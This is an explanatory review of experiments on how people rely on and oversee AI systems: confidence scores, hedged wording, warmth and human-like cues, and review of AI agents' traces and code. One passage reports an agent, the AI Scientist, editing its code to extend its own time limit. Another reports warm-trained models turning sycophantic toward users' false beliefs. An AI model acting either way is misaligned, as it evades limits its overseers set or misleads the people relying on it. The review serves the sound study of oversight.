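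Zhang and colleagues also tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding marital status, the most important attribute, from the AI. This made no significant difference, perhaps because the AI's accuracy on test data fell by only one percentage point without it. In a second experiment, nine people saw a SHAP-style bar chart instead of a score, and the chart did not help them follow the AI more selectively. Only nine people used each version of the display, so the experiments could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

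Operators may also give more weight to an AI's track record than to its confidence. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) had people predict, with an AI's help, whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. The study varied the AI's confidence, its stated accuracy at the start and the accuracy participants observed. Higher confidence made people more likely to believe a prediction was correct but had no reliable effect on how often they followed the AI or how much they said they trusted it. Stated and observed accuracy affected all three. Before participants had seen the AI's record, its confidence accounted for about 11% of the variation in belief but only 0.3% of the variation in agreement.

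The apparent conflict with the census experiment may come from how the two studies used confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues showed each person a mix of high and low scores, so people could treat high-score and low-score cases differently. Rechkemmer and Yin gave different people AIs with different levels of confidence, so each person had less to compare. They also warn that people may read too much into a short record. An AI that is right 75% of the time will get 13 or fewer of 20 predictions right about one time in five, and 17 or more about as often.

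### The confidence people read into prose

Language models usually answer in prose without a confidence score, so people have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. But a model also assigns probabilities to the words it could produce next, and researchers can use these to estimate its confidence in an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these estimates with the judgments of people who saw only the text. The 301 participants rated answers from three models, two on multiple-choice exam questions and one on trivia.

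The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations distinguished them with AUCs of only about 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance, and generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of internal confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so people might overestimate the models less on easier questions. But both sets of AUCs come from the same questions, so the models' internal confidence carried information about errors that their explanations did not convey.

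A second set of experiments varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling whether it was right. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people were using length as a rough sign of quality, as reviewers of scientific papers also seem to do.

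Training may encourage this kind of prose, because developers often train models on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones. Steyvers and colleagues also suggest that once a model has committed to an answer, it tends to continue with text that fits, so its explanation may sound assured even when its internal confidence was low. They did not test either idea.

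Wording also strongly affected participants' confidence, which was lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure" and highest after "I am sure". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people would rely on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% after "I'm sure it's". Phrases that a writer might treat as interchangeable can therefore produce quite different levels of reliance.

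Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. In those ratings, participants' judgments were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they rejected the model's choice, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

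### "I'm not sure, but..."

Hedging can improve decisions when people can check the answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes/no medical questions and let them use the internet. Some participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, with links to sources. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on exactly half. For two groups, they added a hedge to half the answers at random, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

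| Participants' accuracy | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, general hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| When the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |
| All questions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised overall accuracy by about nine percentage points. General hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. With first-person hedges, the catch rate (here, accuracy when the AI was wrong) rose from 33.0% to 47.8%. People accepted correct answers no less often, so they seem to have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as more willing to reject the AI's answers.

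The hedges were placed at random, so they could not have shown which answers were wrong. They more likely prompted people to check. In the first-person group, 34.1% reported doing their own internet search for hedged answers, compared with 23.0% for unhedged ones. Kim and colleagues also found that this group caught 43.6% of errors that had no hedge, compared with 33.0% among people who never saw a hedge. Some hedges may therefore have made people warier of all the answers. However, the separate analysis of right and wrong AI answers was exploratory, and the groups with and without hedges did not differ significantly in internet searches overall.

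Participants who saw first-person hedges wanted to use the system less, although their beliefs about its trustworthiness barely changed. A company that chose its wording by how much people wanted to use the product might have dropped the version that led to better answers. Even with hedges, participants did slightly worse than those who had no AI, partly because of how often the AI was wrong. A more accurate AI could have helped them.

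A later experiment tested whether hedges work better when they appear on wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place but could not see the result. With the AI's ordinary messages, participants accepted 78% of wrong placements and could not tell them from right ones. When the researchers added a precise description of each piece and a hedge on placements they knew to be wrong, participants accepted 36% of wrong placements and still accepted 74% of right ones.

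A real product doesn't have researchers to mark its errors. When Poelitz and colleagues placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, people deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. That uncertainty separated right from wrong placements only slightly better than chance (an AUC of about 0.55). The study suggests that such hedges can do more harm than good. Poorly placed hedges did help in Kim and colleagues' experiment, which may be because participants there investigated, whereas Poelitz and colleagues' participants were judging recordings and could not.

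### When people discount a confident AI

Some people make the opposite mistake and override an AI that is confident and right. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), 1,501 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, could search the web and earned a bonus for each correct answer. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI.

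The averages are similar because two large differences largely offset each other. Participants did worse than if they had followed the AI when it put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, and better when it was less certain. At a probability of 50%, where the AI was no better than a coin toss, they were right 62% of the time. These participants met the second condition for a useful score, but they lost much of the benefit by overruling the AI when it was confident.

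Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own evidence, not to distrust of the AI. In an invented example, the AI gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, which is odds of 9 to 1. A participant then finds a web page that should triple the odds of "false". That leaves odds of 3 to 1 in favor of "true", so the participant should still agree with the AI. But a participant who accepts the AI's 90% and treats the page as multiplying the odds of "false" by 12 gets odds of 3 to 4 for "true" and wrongly answers "false".

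*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small experiment. Participants were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answers, although the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. For each extra point of confidence in their own first answer, the odds that they adopted a conflicting AI answer were about 42% lower. Their low accuracy suggests that many of the answers they held on to were not well founded.

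People may be especially reluctant to follow an AI when it makes an accusation. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people judge whether personal stories were true, with help from a fictitious lie detector. Participants moved further from the detector's judgments as its confidence rose, particularly when it labeled a story a lie. With a detector that was right 89% of the time, participants' judgments had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the detector alone.

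The measure exaggerates how often people rejected confident judgments. The detector and the participants both used a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). Someone who ignored the detector and always left the slider at zero would be 5 points from a judgment of −5 but 45 points from one of −45. Someone who moved it to −20 would agree that the story was a lie but still be 25 points from the judgment of −45. This problem doesn't explain why people moved further from confident accusations but not from equally confident judgments that a story was true. Loconte and colleagues suggest this happened because people tend to assume others are honest and because calling someone a liar carries a social penalty.

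### Showing, hiding or wording confidence

A bank can use past cases to check both conditions before it shows a score. It can work out whether wrong recommendations had lower scores and whether operators working alone did better than the AI on low-scoring cases. If the scores barely distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones, it is probably better to leave them out. If the scores distinguish them well but operators do no better than the AI on low-scoring cases, a low score can still be a reason to look at the payslips or stop an action before it does damage, but not a reason to reverse the decision.

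The score doesn't need to be very precise. In a second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that people were right 72.3% of the time when they saw the AI's exact probability and 72.5% when it was limited to three values (24%, 57% or 81%). With no AI assessment, they were right 68.9% of the time. That difference reflects the AI's help as a whole, because hiding the probability also hid which answer the AI favored.

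Accuracy was highest, at 74.9%, when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest after seeing its probability. Human judgment may also become less valuable as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best division of work between people and the AI would be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

When an interface hides the confidence score, people can still judge the AI's confidence by its tone and the length of its answer. A bank that shows written rationales could keep them about the same length for strong and weak recommendations, and use a few fixed phrases that each correspond to a measured range of accuracy. Hedging every recommendation wouldn't help operators decide which ones to check first.

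Even accurate confidence scores can lead operators to miss more of the errors that the AI scored highly. In the bank example, operators who saw the scores caught more errors overall, but the number of high-scoring errors they caught fell from 15 to 10. Some of the most damaging errors may be high-scoring, such as a recommendation scored at 94% for which the AI counted a salary twice. To catch these, operators would also have to check some high-scoring cases against the original documents.

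## Names, voices, warmth and other human-like cues

A confidence score can help operators because it may be lower when the AI is wrong, but a human name or a friendly greeting is usually the same on every answer. If a bank names its loan software David and puts a cheerful greeting above each recommendation, the loan officer sees the same name and greeting even when the software has counted an applicant's salary twice.

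Researchers call this anthropomorphic design, which means making software look or behave like a person. Their experiments vary several cues.

| Cue | Example | Why it could raise trust |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "David" instead of "bot#156" | It suggests someone who will answer for the advice |
| Face | A photo of an adviser | People judge competence from appearance |
| Voice | Breaths, pauses, lively intonation | Listeners judge how sure a speaker is from how they talk |
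| First-person speech | "I've looked through your file" | It implies that someone did the work with care |
| Small talk | A question about the user's day | It creates familiarity |
| Warmth | Praise, sympathy, emojis | It suggests good intentions |
| Apology | "Sorry, I got that wrong" | It suggests that the next answer will be better |

Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, attribute some of this trust to the halo effect, in which people who notice one good quality, such as politeness, assume others, such as accuracy. They compare chatbots to skilled salespeople, whose friendliness serves the company that employs them. They make this case by argument and report no experiment of their own.

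Hesitation can be a useful sign that a person is unsure, but a designer can make a synthetic voice hesitate in every sentence, including the correct ones. An apology shows the operator that the last answer was wrong, but it is no evidence about the next one unless someone has fixed the fault.

Cues that are the same whether an answer is right or wrong can still change how readily operators accept answers. Such cues could also make operators worse at spotting errors if they cause operators to check less.

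### A talking car and advice that gets worse

Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, put people in a driving simulator. Those whose self-driving car had a name (Iris), a gender and a voice reported trusting it more than those whose car drove itself in the same way without these features. They also blamed the car less for a crash that another driver had caused. The experiment did not test whether participants would take over from a car that was making a mistake.

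In *Almost Human*, de Visser and colleagues (2016) gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a person, and gradually made the advice less reliable. People's trust held up better when the adviser was more human-like. When the advisers also tried to repair trust, as a person might by apologizing, the differences in trust among them largely disappeared.

Durable trust can help by stopping an operator from abandoning a good system after one mistake, but it may also make the operator slow to override a system that is getting worse.

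### The extroverted financial adviser

The best-known recent result comes from Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* They recruited 64 people from a university who were interested in investing and assigned half of them to a study of the adviser's personality, where 31 remained after exclusions.

Each participant played an investor described in a short text, such as a cautious saver who wanted regular dividends. An adviser built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, first interviewed the participant about the investor's preferences. The participant then discussed four stocks with it, one at a time, and ranked the stocks by how much they would want to invest in each. Everyone did this twice, with a different investor each time. One adviser was instructed to be extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other to be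 conscientious and more anxious.

The researchers measured the quality of the guidance by comparing each participant's ranking with one based on a financial expert's scores. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Participants also rated each adviser from 1 to 7.

| | Extroverted | Conscientious | p-value |
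|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the expert's ranking | 0.12 | 0.26 | not reported |
| Willing to use the adviser | 5.46 | 4.89 | .005 |
| Content to rely on the adviser | 5.15 | 5.04 | .60 |
| Adviser knows the stock well | 6.08 | 5.96 | .54 |

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that participants trusted the extroverted adviser more although its guidance was worse. Both parts of that conclusion are less certain than they sound. Among all participants, only willingness to use the adviser differed significantly. Emotional trust (being content to rely on the adviser) was significantly higher only among people whose preferences both advisers had understood reasonably well, at 5.24 against 4.71 (p = .034). The averages suggest that this group had 17 people. With seven ratings tested in two groups, one result of that strength could easily be due to chance.

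The gap in guidance could also be due to chance. If people ranked four stocks at random, their correlations with the expert would have a standard deviation of about 0.58. The average difference between two advisers across 31 people would have a standard error of roughly 0.15, about the size of the gap the study found.

The personality also changed the advice itself. The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to leave out serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain words. If participants did choose worse with the extroverted adviser, they may have done so because it left out those drawbacks, but the study can't separate that effect from the effect of a cheerful manner.

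The other half of the study gives clearer evidence that ratings can miss differences in quality. Twenty-nine people compared an adviser that had their investor's preferences with one that did not. When the interview had captured most of those preferences, the match with the expert was 0.48, against 0.11 for the adviser without them. Participants rated the two advisers similarly on both trust questions. Takayanagi and colleagues measured self-reported trust and the quality of final choices, but did not record whether participants checked the advice or rejected particular errors.

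### Effects on trust ratings

Warmth can raise trust ratings when people compare several versions of a chatbot. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 58 people chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 instructed to show low, medium or high warmth and competence. Going from low to high warmth raised trust ratings by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, with nearly all of the increase between low and medium. Going from low to high competence raised trust ratings by 2.3 points. A separate group of 57 people rated a chatbot that seemed to share the user's feelings as more human but no more trustworthy.

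In a much larger experiment, reported in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) assigned 1,256 people to one of eight versions of a chatbot that recommended an investment. The versions combined a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or a code, and human-like or machine-like communication. Neither the cues nor their combinations significantly changed how competent people thought the chatbot was or how much emotional trust they had in it. With roughly 630 people on each side of each comparison, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 0.2 points on either seven-point scale.

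The abstract instead gives the impression that human-likeness lowers perceived risk by increasing trust. That claim is based on correlations within one questionnaire. People who found the chatbot more human-like also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.59 for emotional trust. But this could also happen if some people give high ratings to everything, or if liking the advice makes a chatbot seem both more human and more trustworthy.

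The cues also did little to make the chatbot seem human. Human-like communication raised its human-likeness rating by 0.29 points and the photo raised it by 0.20, while the name made no difference. Even if the correlation between human-likeness and emotional trust were entirely causal, a 0.29-point increase in human-likeness would add only about 0.12 points of emotional trust. Reani and colleagues collected only self-reports, so their results do not show whether anyone would have checked or refused the recommendation.

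Reani and colleagues' result may differ from Kadambi and colleagues' because of the study designs. Kadambi and colleagues' participants saw nine versions of the chatbot, including some with very little warmth, so they could compare them. Reani and colleagues' participants each saw one version, as most operators do at work.

Displays of ability seem to have little effect on trust either. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, added an AI assistant to a Reddit page for 270 Reddit users. It showed either a summary of the post alone or a summary with topic tags and a fact-check, with or without a panel explaining the output. People who saw all three functions rated the assistant as more versatile. After correction for multiple tests, neither the extra functions nor the panel significantly changed how intelligent or human-like the assistant seemed, or how much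 people trusted its ability, its honesty and principles, or its concern for the user.

This study also relied on self-reports. Mao and colleagues found that people who saw the assistant as more human-like were more likely to think it had their interests at heart. But these people did not rate its ability reliably higher once the researchers accounted for perceived intelligence. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a human-like manner has more to do with beliefs about a system's intentions than with beliefs about its accuracy.

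### Checking and overriding

A human-like voice made no detectable difference to what people did in the experiment reported in *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 81 people eight descriptions of symptoms. For each description, participants chose one of three diagnoses, heard a scripted AI recommendation and chose again. Half of the recommendations came in an expressive voice with audible breaths and "ähm" (the study was in German), and half in a flat, lowered synthetic voice. The wording was the same in both.

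In an experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Which of two voices the AI used had no significant effect on these rates, although participants heard the voices as markedly different. The researchers measured reliance, but they weren't doctors and did not score the diagnoses for correctness, so the experiment can't show whether a voice affects correct overrides.

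*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants, advised by three AIs, predicted people's incomes, whether offenders would reoffend and whether speed daters would want to meet again. One version gave the AIs photos, names and a conversational tone. The researchers counted how often participants who had started with the right answer kept it when the AI advice was wrong.

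| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Standard AIs | Human-like AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 38% | 43% |
| Reoffending | 68% | 74% |
| Dating | 58% | 56% |

None of these differences was significant, nor were those in accuracy or overall reliance. But only about 30 people did each task with the human-like AIs, so the experiment could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. Its comparison group also came from an earlier study, which makes the comparison weaker than one between groups recruited together.

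*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that warmth affects overrides. In the study, 199 people answered six factual questions with four options each, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones. For the warm version, a model rewrote the neutral answers with emotional language and emojis, and the researchers added "Amazing question!" at the start and a friendly offer of more help at the end. Participants could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

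With the warm chatbot, participants had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (p = .030). Someone who would otherwise have caught 50% of the wrong answers would catch about 33%. The true effect could be anywhere from a very small increase in the odds to nearly a fourfold one.

Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was significant only for wrong answers. But the odds of agreeing with a right answer were also about 1.9 times as high (p = .057), so there is little reason to think that warmth affected wrong answers more. Warmth seems to have made participants more willing to accept anything the chatbot said. The researchers also adjusted for participants' general trust in chatbots, which they measured after the task. Warmth may have changed that trust too, so the estimates could be too high or too low.

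Warmth had no significant effect on checking. Checking depended mostly on the person, with 82 participants visiting non-AI websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth mattered when participants had to choose between conflicting sources. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when asked how they had decided what to trust, and four of them saw it as a reason to trust the chatbot less.

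Final accuracy did not change significantly either, even on the questions the chatbot got wrong. On those questions, anyone who rejected its answer still had to choose among three others.

### When training for warmth changes the answers

These experiments examine how a friendly manner affects the reader, but training a model to be friendly can also make the model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to sound warmer while keeping the content. They then trained five models on the rewritten responses and compared them with the original models.

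On questions about medicine, trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The last result matters for oversight because an operator may tell the AI what they think the answer is, and a model trained for warmth is more likely to agree if they are wrong.

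The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth caused the errors, rather than training in general. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest one dropped in knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests could therefore miss the problem. All five models date from 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues say that companies with more sophisticated training may avoid some of the loss.

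An invented example shows how the two effects combine. With the bank's interface A, operators caught half of the AI's 100 errors in 1,000 cases. Suppose training the AI for warmth adds 70 errors. Suppose also that warm wording lowers the catch rate to 33% and raises acceptance of correct output from 90% to 95%, roughly as the odds in Yazan and colleagues' experiment imply.

| Per 1,000 cases | AI's errors | Errors let through | Final accuracy |
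|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, neutral wording | 100 | 50 | 86% |
| Original model, warm wording | 100 | 67 | 89% |
| Warm-trained model, neutral wording | 170 | 85 | 83% |
| Warm-trained model, warm wording | 170 | 114 | 84% |

As with interface B, warm wording raises final accuracy but lets more errors through, whichever model the bank uses. The bank could undo the effect on operators by rewriting the output in a neutral style, but the 70 extra errors would remain. Testing the model without operators would reveal those errors but not the fall in the catch rate.

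### An experiment on wrong output

Four of the seven recent experiments with human participants described here collected ratings of trust or trustworthiness as a main result. Only *The Decision to Verify* and *More Isn't Always Better* scored how people handled wrong output. Their results conflict on whether human-like cues matter, and neither experiment was large enough to settle the question.

A better experiment could give loan officers 40 recommendations, ten of them wrong in ways that the applicants' documents reveal. Half the officers would get the recommendations in neutral wording, and half would get the same ones in warm wording. Separate reviewers would first confirm that both versions contain the same facts, drawbacks and expressions of doubt, since hedged wording can change reliance by itself. Further groups could each get a name, a photo or a voice, to show which cue causes any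 effect.

The researchers would record which documents each officer opened, and report acceptance of correct output separately from the catch rate. Mishra and colleagues show a useful way to compare the two in their used-car experiment, plotting acceptance of correct advice on one axis and the catch rate on the other. If a display only makes people agree more often, the catch rate falls by about one point for each point that acceptance rises, a slope of −1. A cue that helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice would raise both. The slope from their barest display to their fullest was −0.88.

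By a standard calculation, detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of errors that officers catch would take about 385 independent decisions on wrong output in each group. Decisions by the same officer tend to be alike, so if each officer sees ten errors, a realistic figure is about 110 officers per group. A second stage could make the AI gradually less reliable, with and without apologies, and measure how many errors officers let through before they start to override it.

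## Reviewing and approving the work of AI agents

So far the bank's AI has made a recommendation and left the rest to the loan officer. The bank could also connect it to email, customer records and the payment system so that it can request missing payslips from the applicant, update the file and send the offer. It would then be an AI agent, which is software that uses a language model to plan a task and carries out the steps with other programs. Programmers use agents to write and run code, and other people use them to search the web, fill in forms and buy things.

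An agent's operator has to judge its actions as well as its result. An agent might write a correct report but delete a folder along the way, and the report would not show the deletion. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh point out that an agent can misread the operator's goal, make a poor plan or carry out a good plan badly. One of their examples is the AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

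A pause button is of little use to an operator who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Passi and Singh argue that operators can intervene in time only if they already know what the agent can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it.

### What the operator sees

Most agents show the operator some mix of the following.

| Display | What it contains | What the operator can miss |
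|---|---|---|
| Plan | The steps the agent intends to take | A step that the agent skips or does badly |
| Trace | A record of the agent's steps and sources, often with summaries and screenshots | A small error in a long record |
| Test results | Whether the agent's code passed automatic tests | A fault that no test covers |
| Permission prompt | A single action to allow or refuse | What the action will do, if the prompt shows only a command |

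For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they use these displays. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and when they did, they skimmed. They put most of their effort into reviewing the finished code and preparing the task, for example by splitting it into small pieces and drafting a plan with the agent. One developer read and approved every line, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

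Developers also took shortcuts when reviewing the code. Some treated a good plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, although the agent wrote the plan before it did the work. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. These shortcuts save time and often do no harm. The interviews can't show how common they are, especially since 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers.

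Permission prompts should help with actions that leave no mark on the finished code, but the prompts can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports the study examined. In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information.

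Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still often approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 20% said they logged or audited what the agent did.

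Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and tire of prompts. All of these figures are self-reported.

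### Long traces and reasonable plans

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed work on traces. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for an agent that browses the web and runs code. The operator can edit the agent's plan before the agent starts. While the agent works, the interface shows screenshots of the browser next to a column of text that describes each action and summarizes each group of actions. The agent asks permission before doing anything irreversible.

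In the first study, participants tried to complete tasks correctly using the agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Participants found the agent's trace long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final result.

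The researchers then designed three shorter summaries. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions in order. The second explained the answer in a paragraph, with links to screenshots. The third listed the requirements for a correct answer, checked off those the agent had met, and listed the agent's assumptions. Participants looked at finished tasks and decided whether each result was correct. They could also answer that they had too little information, which the researchers counted as right for some tasks.

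| | Flowchart | Paragraph with links | Requirements list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results judged correctly | 39% (9 of 23) | 52% (12 of 23) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| Right results judged correctly | 92% (11 of 12) | 83% (10 of 12) | 100% (12 of 12) |
| Average time per task | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

Participants judged both right and wrong results more accurately with the requirements list, which suggests that it helped them tell the two apart. But each design had its own three tasks, two with wrong results and one with a right result, so the errors shown with the requirements list may have been easier to find. Participants also spent about a third longer with the list and went back to the full trace more often, so they may have done better because they checked more carefully.

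Participants who accepted a wrong result often cited the agent's process as the reason. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable", and another that the steps "seem logical". A sensible process is some evidence that the answer is right, but it can't rule out a mistake within a step. In the aquarium task, the right plan is to look up both sets of prices, add up the day tickets for four visits and subtract. An agent that invents the youth price can otherwise follow this plan and still get the wrong answer. A flowchart shows the plan clearly but leaves out much of the detail where such an error would be.

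Seeing the agent's process can also help operators notice missing steps. One participant rejected a result because the agent had skipped a required check of whether a reviewer had children. Participants also felt lost when a summary gave too little detail about the order of events. Hiding the process altogether would therefore remove one way operators find missing steps.

For the final study, the researchers attached the requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Clicking on a requirement took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight results, half of which were wrong. They used the ordinary trace for four results and the new interface for the other four. They had about five minutes per result and could use the web.

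| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| All results judged correctly | 72.9% (35 of 48) | 77.1% (37 of 48) |
| Wrong results rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right result (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average time to reject a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

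The paper doesn't list separate counts for right and wrong results, but they follow from its average confidence ratings. By those counts, the catch rate was 54% with both interfaces, so the whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer wrongful overrides.

The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary trace, participants were less confident when they accepted a wrong result than when they accepted a right one, so rechecking the results they were unsure of would have caught some of the errors they missed. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both cases, so their doubts no longer helped them decide which results to recheck.

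With so few participants, none of these differences is well established. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues express each one in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. They estimate that accuracy rose by 0.18, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.52 to a gain of 0.94, so the new interface could have made people moderately worse or much better. The interval for time to reject a wrong result also includes zero. Confidence in missed errors rose by an estimated 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 22 ratings as independent although at most 12 people gave them.

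The researchers think the green check marks in the requirements lists may have contributed to the rise in confidence, but they didn't test a version without them. The explanation is plausible because the researchers wrote the lists by hand and followed the agent's own account of its work. If the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, the list showed a check mark. A participant who relied on the marks would then have been surest about some of the claims that needed checking.

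The results may also differ outside the laboratory. Many participants repeated the task themselves on the web, which could have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday use.

### Checks that could not reveal the error

The operator of a coding agent can run the agent's code, which gives firmer evidence than a trace. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people make good use of that evidence. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the tests supplied with the task. In the last two it had a visible failure, where the tests failed and a comment pointed to the problem.

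Participants could hand in a task only after the code passed the tests, so they couldn't easily ignore a visible failure. The researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code was correct. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results, or 39%. In the other 43 cases they handed in defective code, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly as high after a miss as after a fix, at 4.12 against 4.30 in the first half of the session and 3.94 against 4.22 in the second.

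Participants who missed defects had usually done some checking. The researchers tracked each silent defect through the stages that could have led to a fix.

| Stage | Silent defects that reached it (of 71) |
|---|---|
| The participant checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| A check addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognized the defect | 30 |
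| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the remaining two defects without a targeted check. The largest drop, 25 defects, was between the first and second stages. Many participants ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to check its own code, without deciding what might be wrong with it.

One task shows why such checks don't help. The agent had to write code that added up each member's charges and subtracted any refunds, but its code ignored refunds. An example with no refund gives the same total whether the code is right or wrong, so a participant could run it 20 times without finding the defect. An example with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because correct code gives zero and the agent's code gives the full charge.

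Nine of 12 participants fixed the defect in the refund task. In another task, merging overlapping time slots, the agent's code also merged back-to-back classes. Only one of 12 participants fixed that defect, although average confidence was 4.08, compared with 4.50 on the refund task. Because fix rates varied so much between defects, the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

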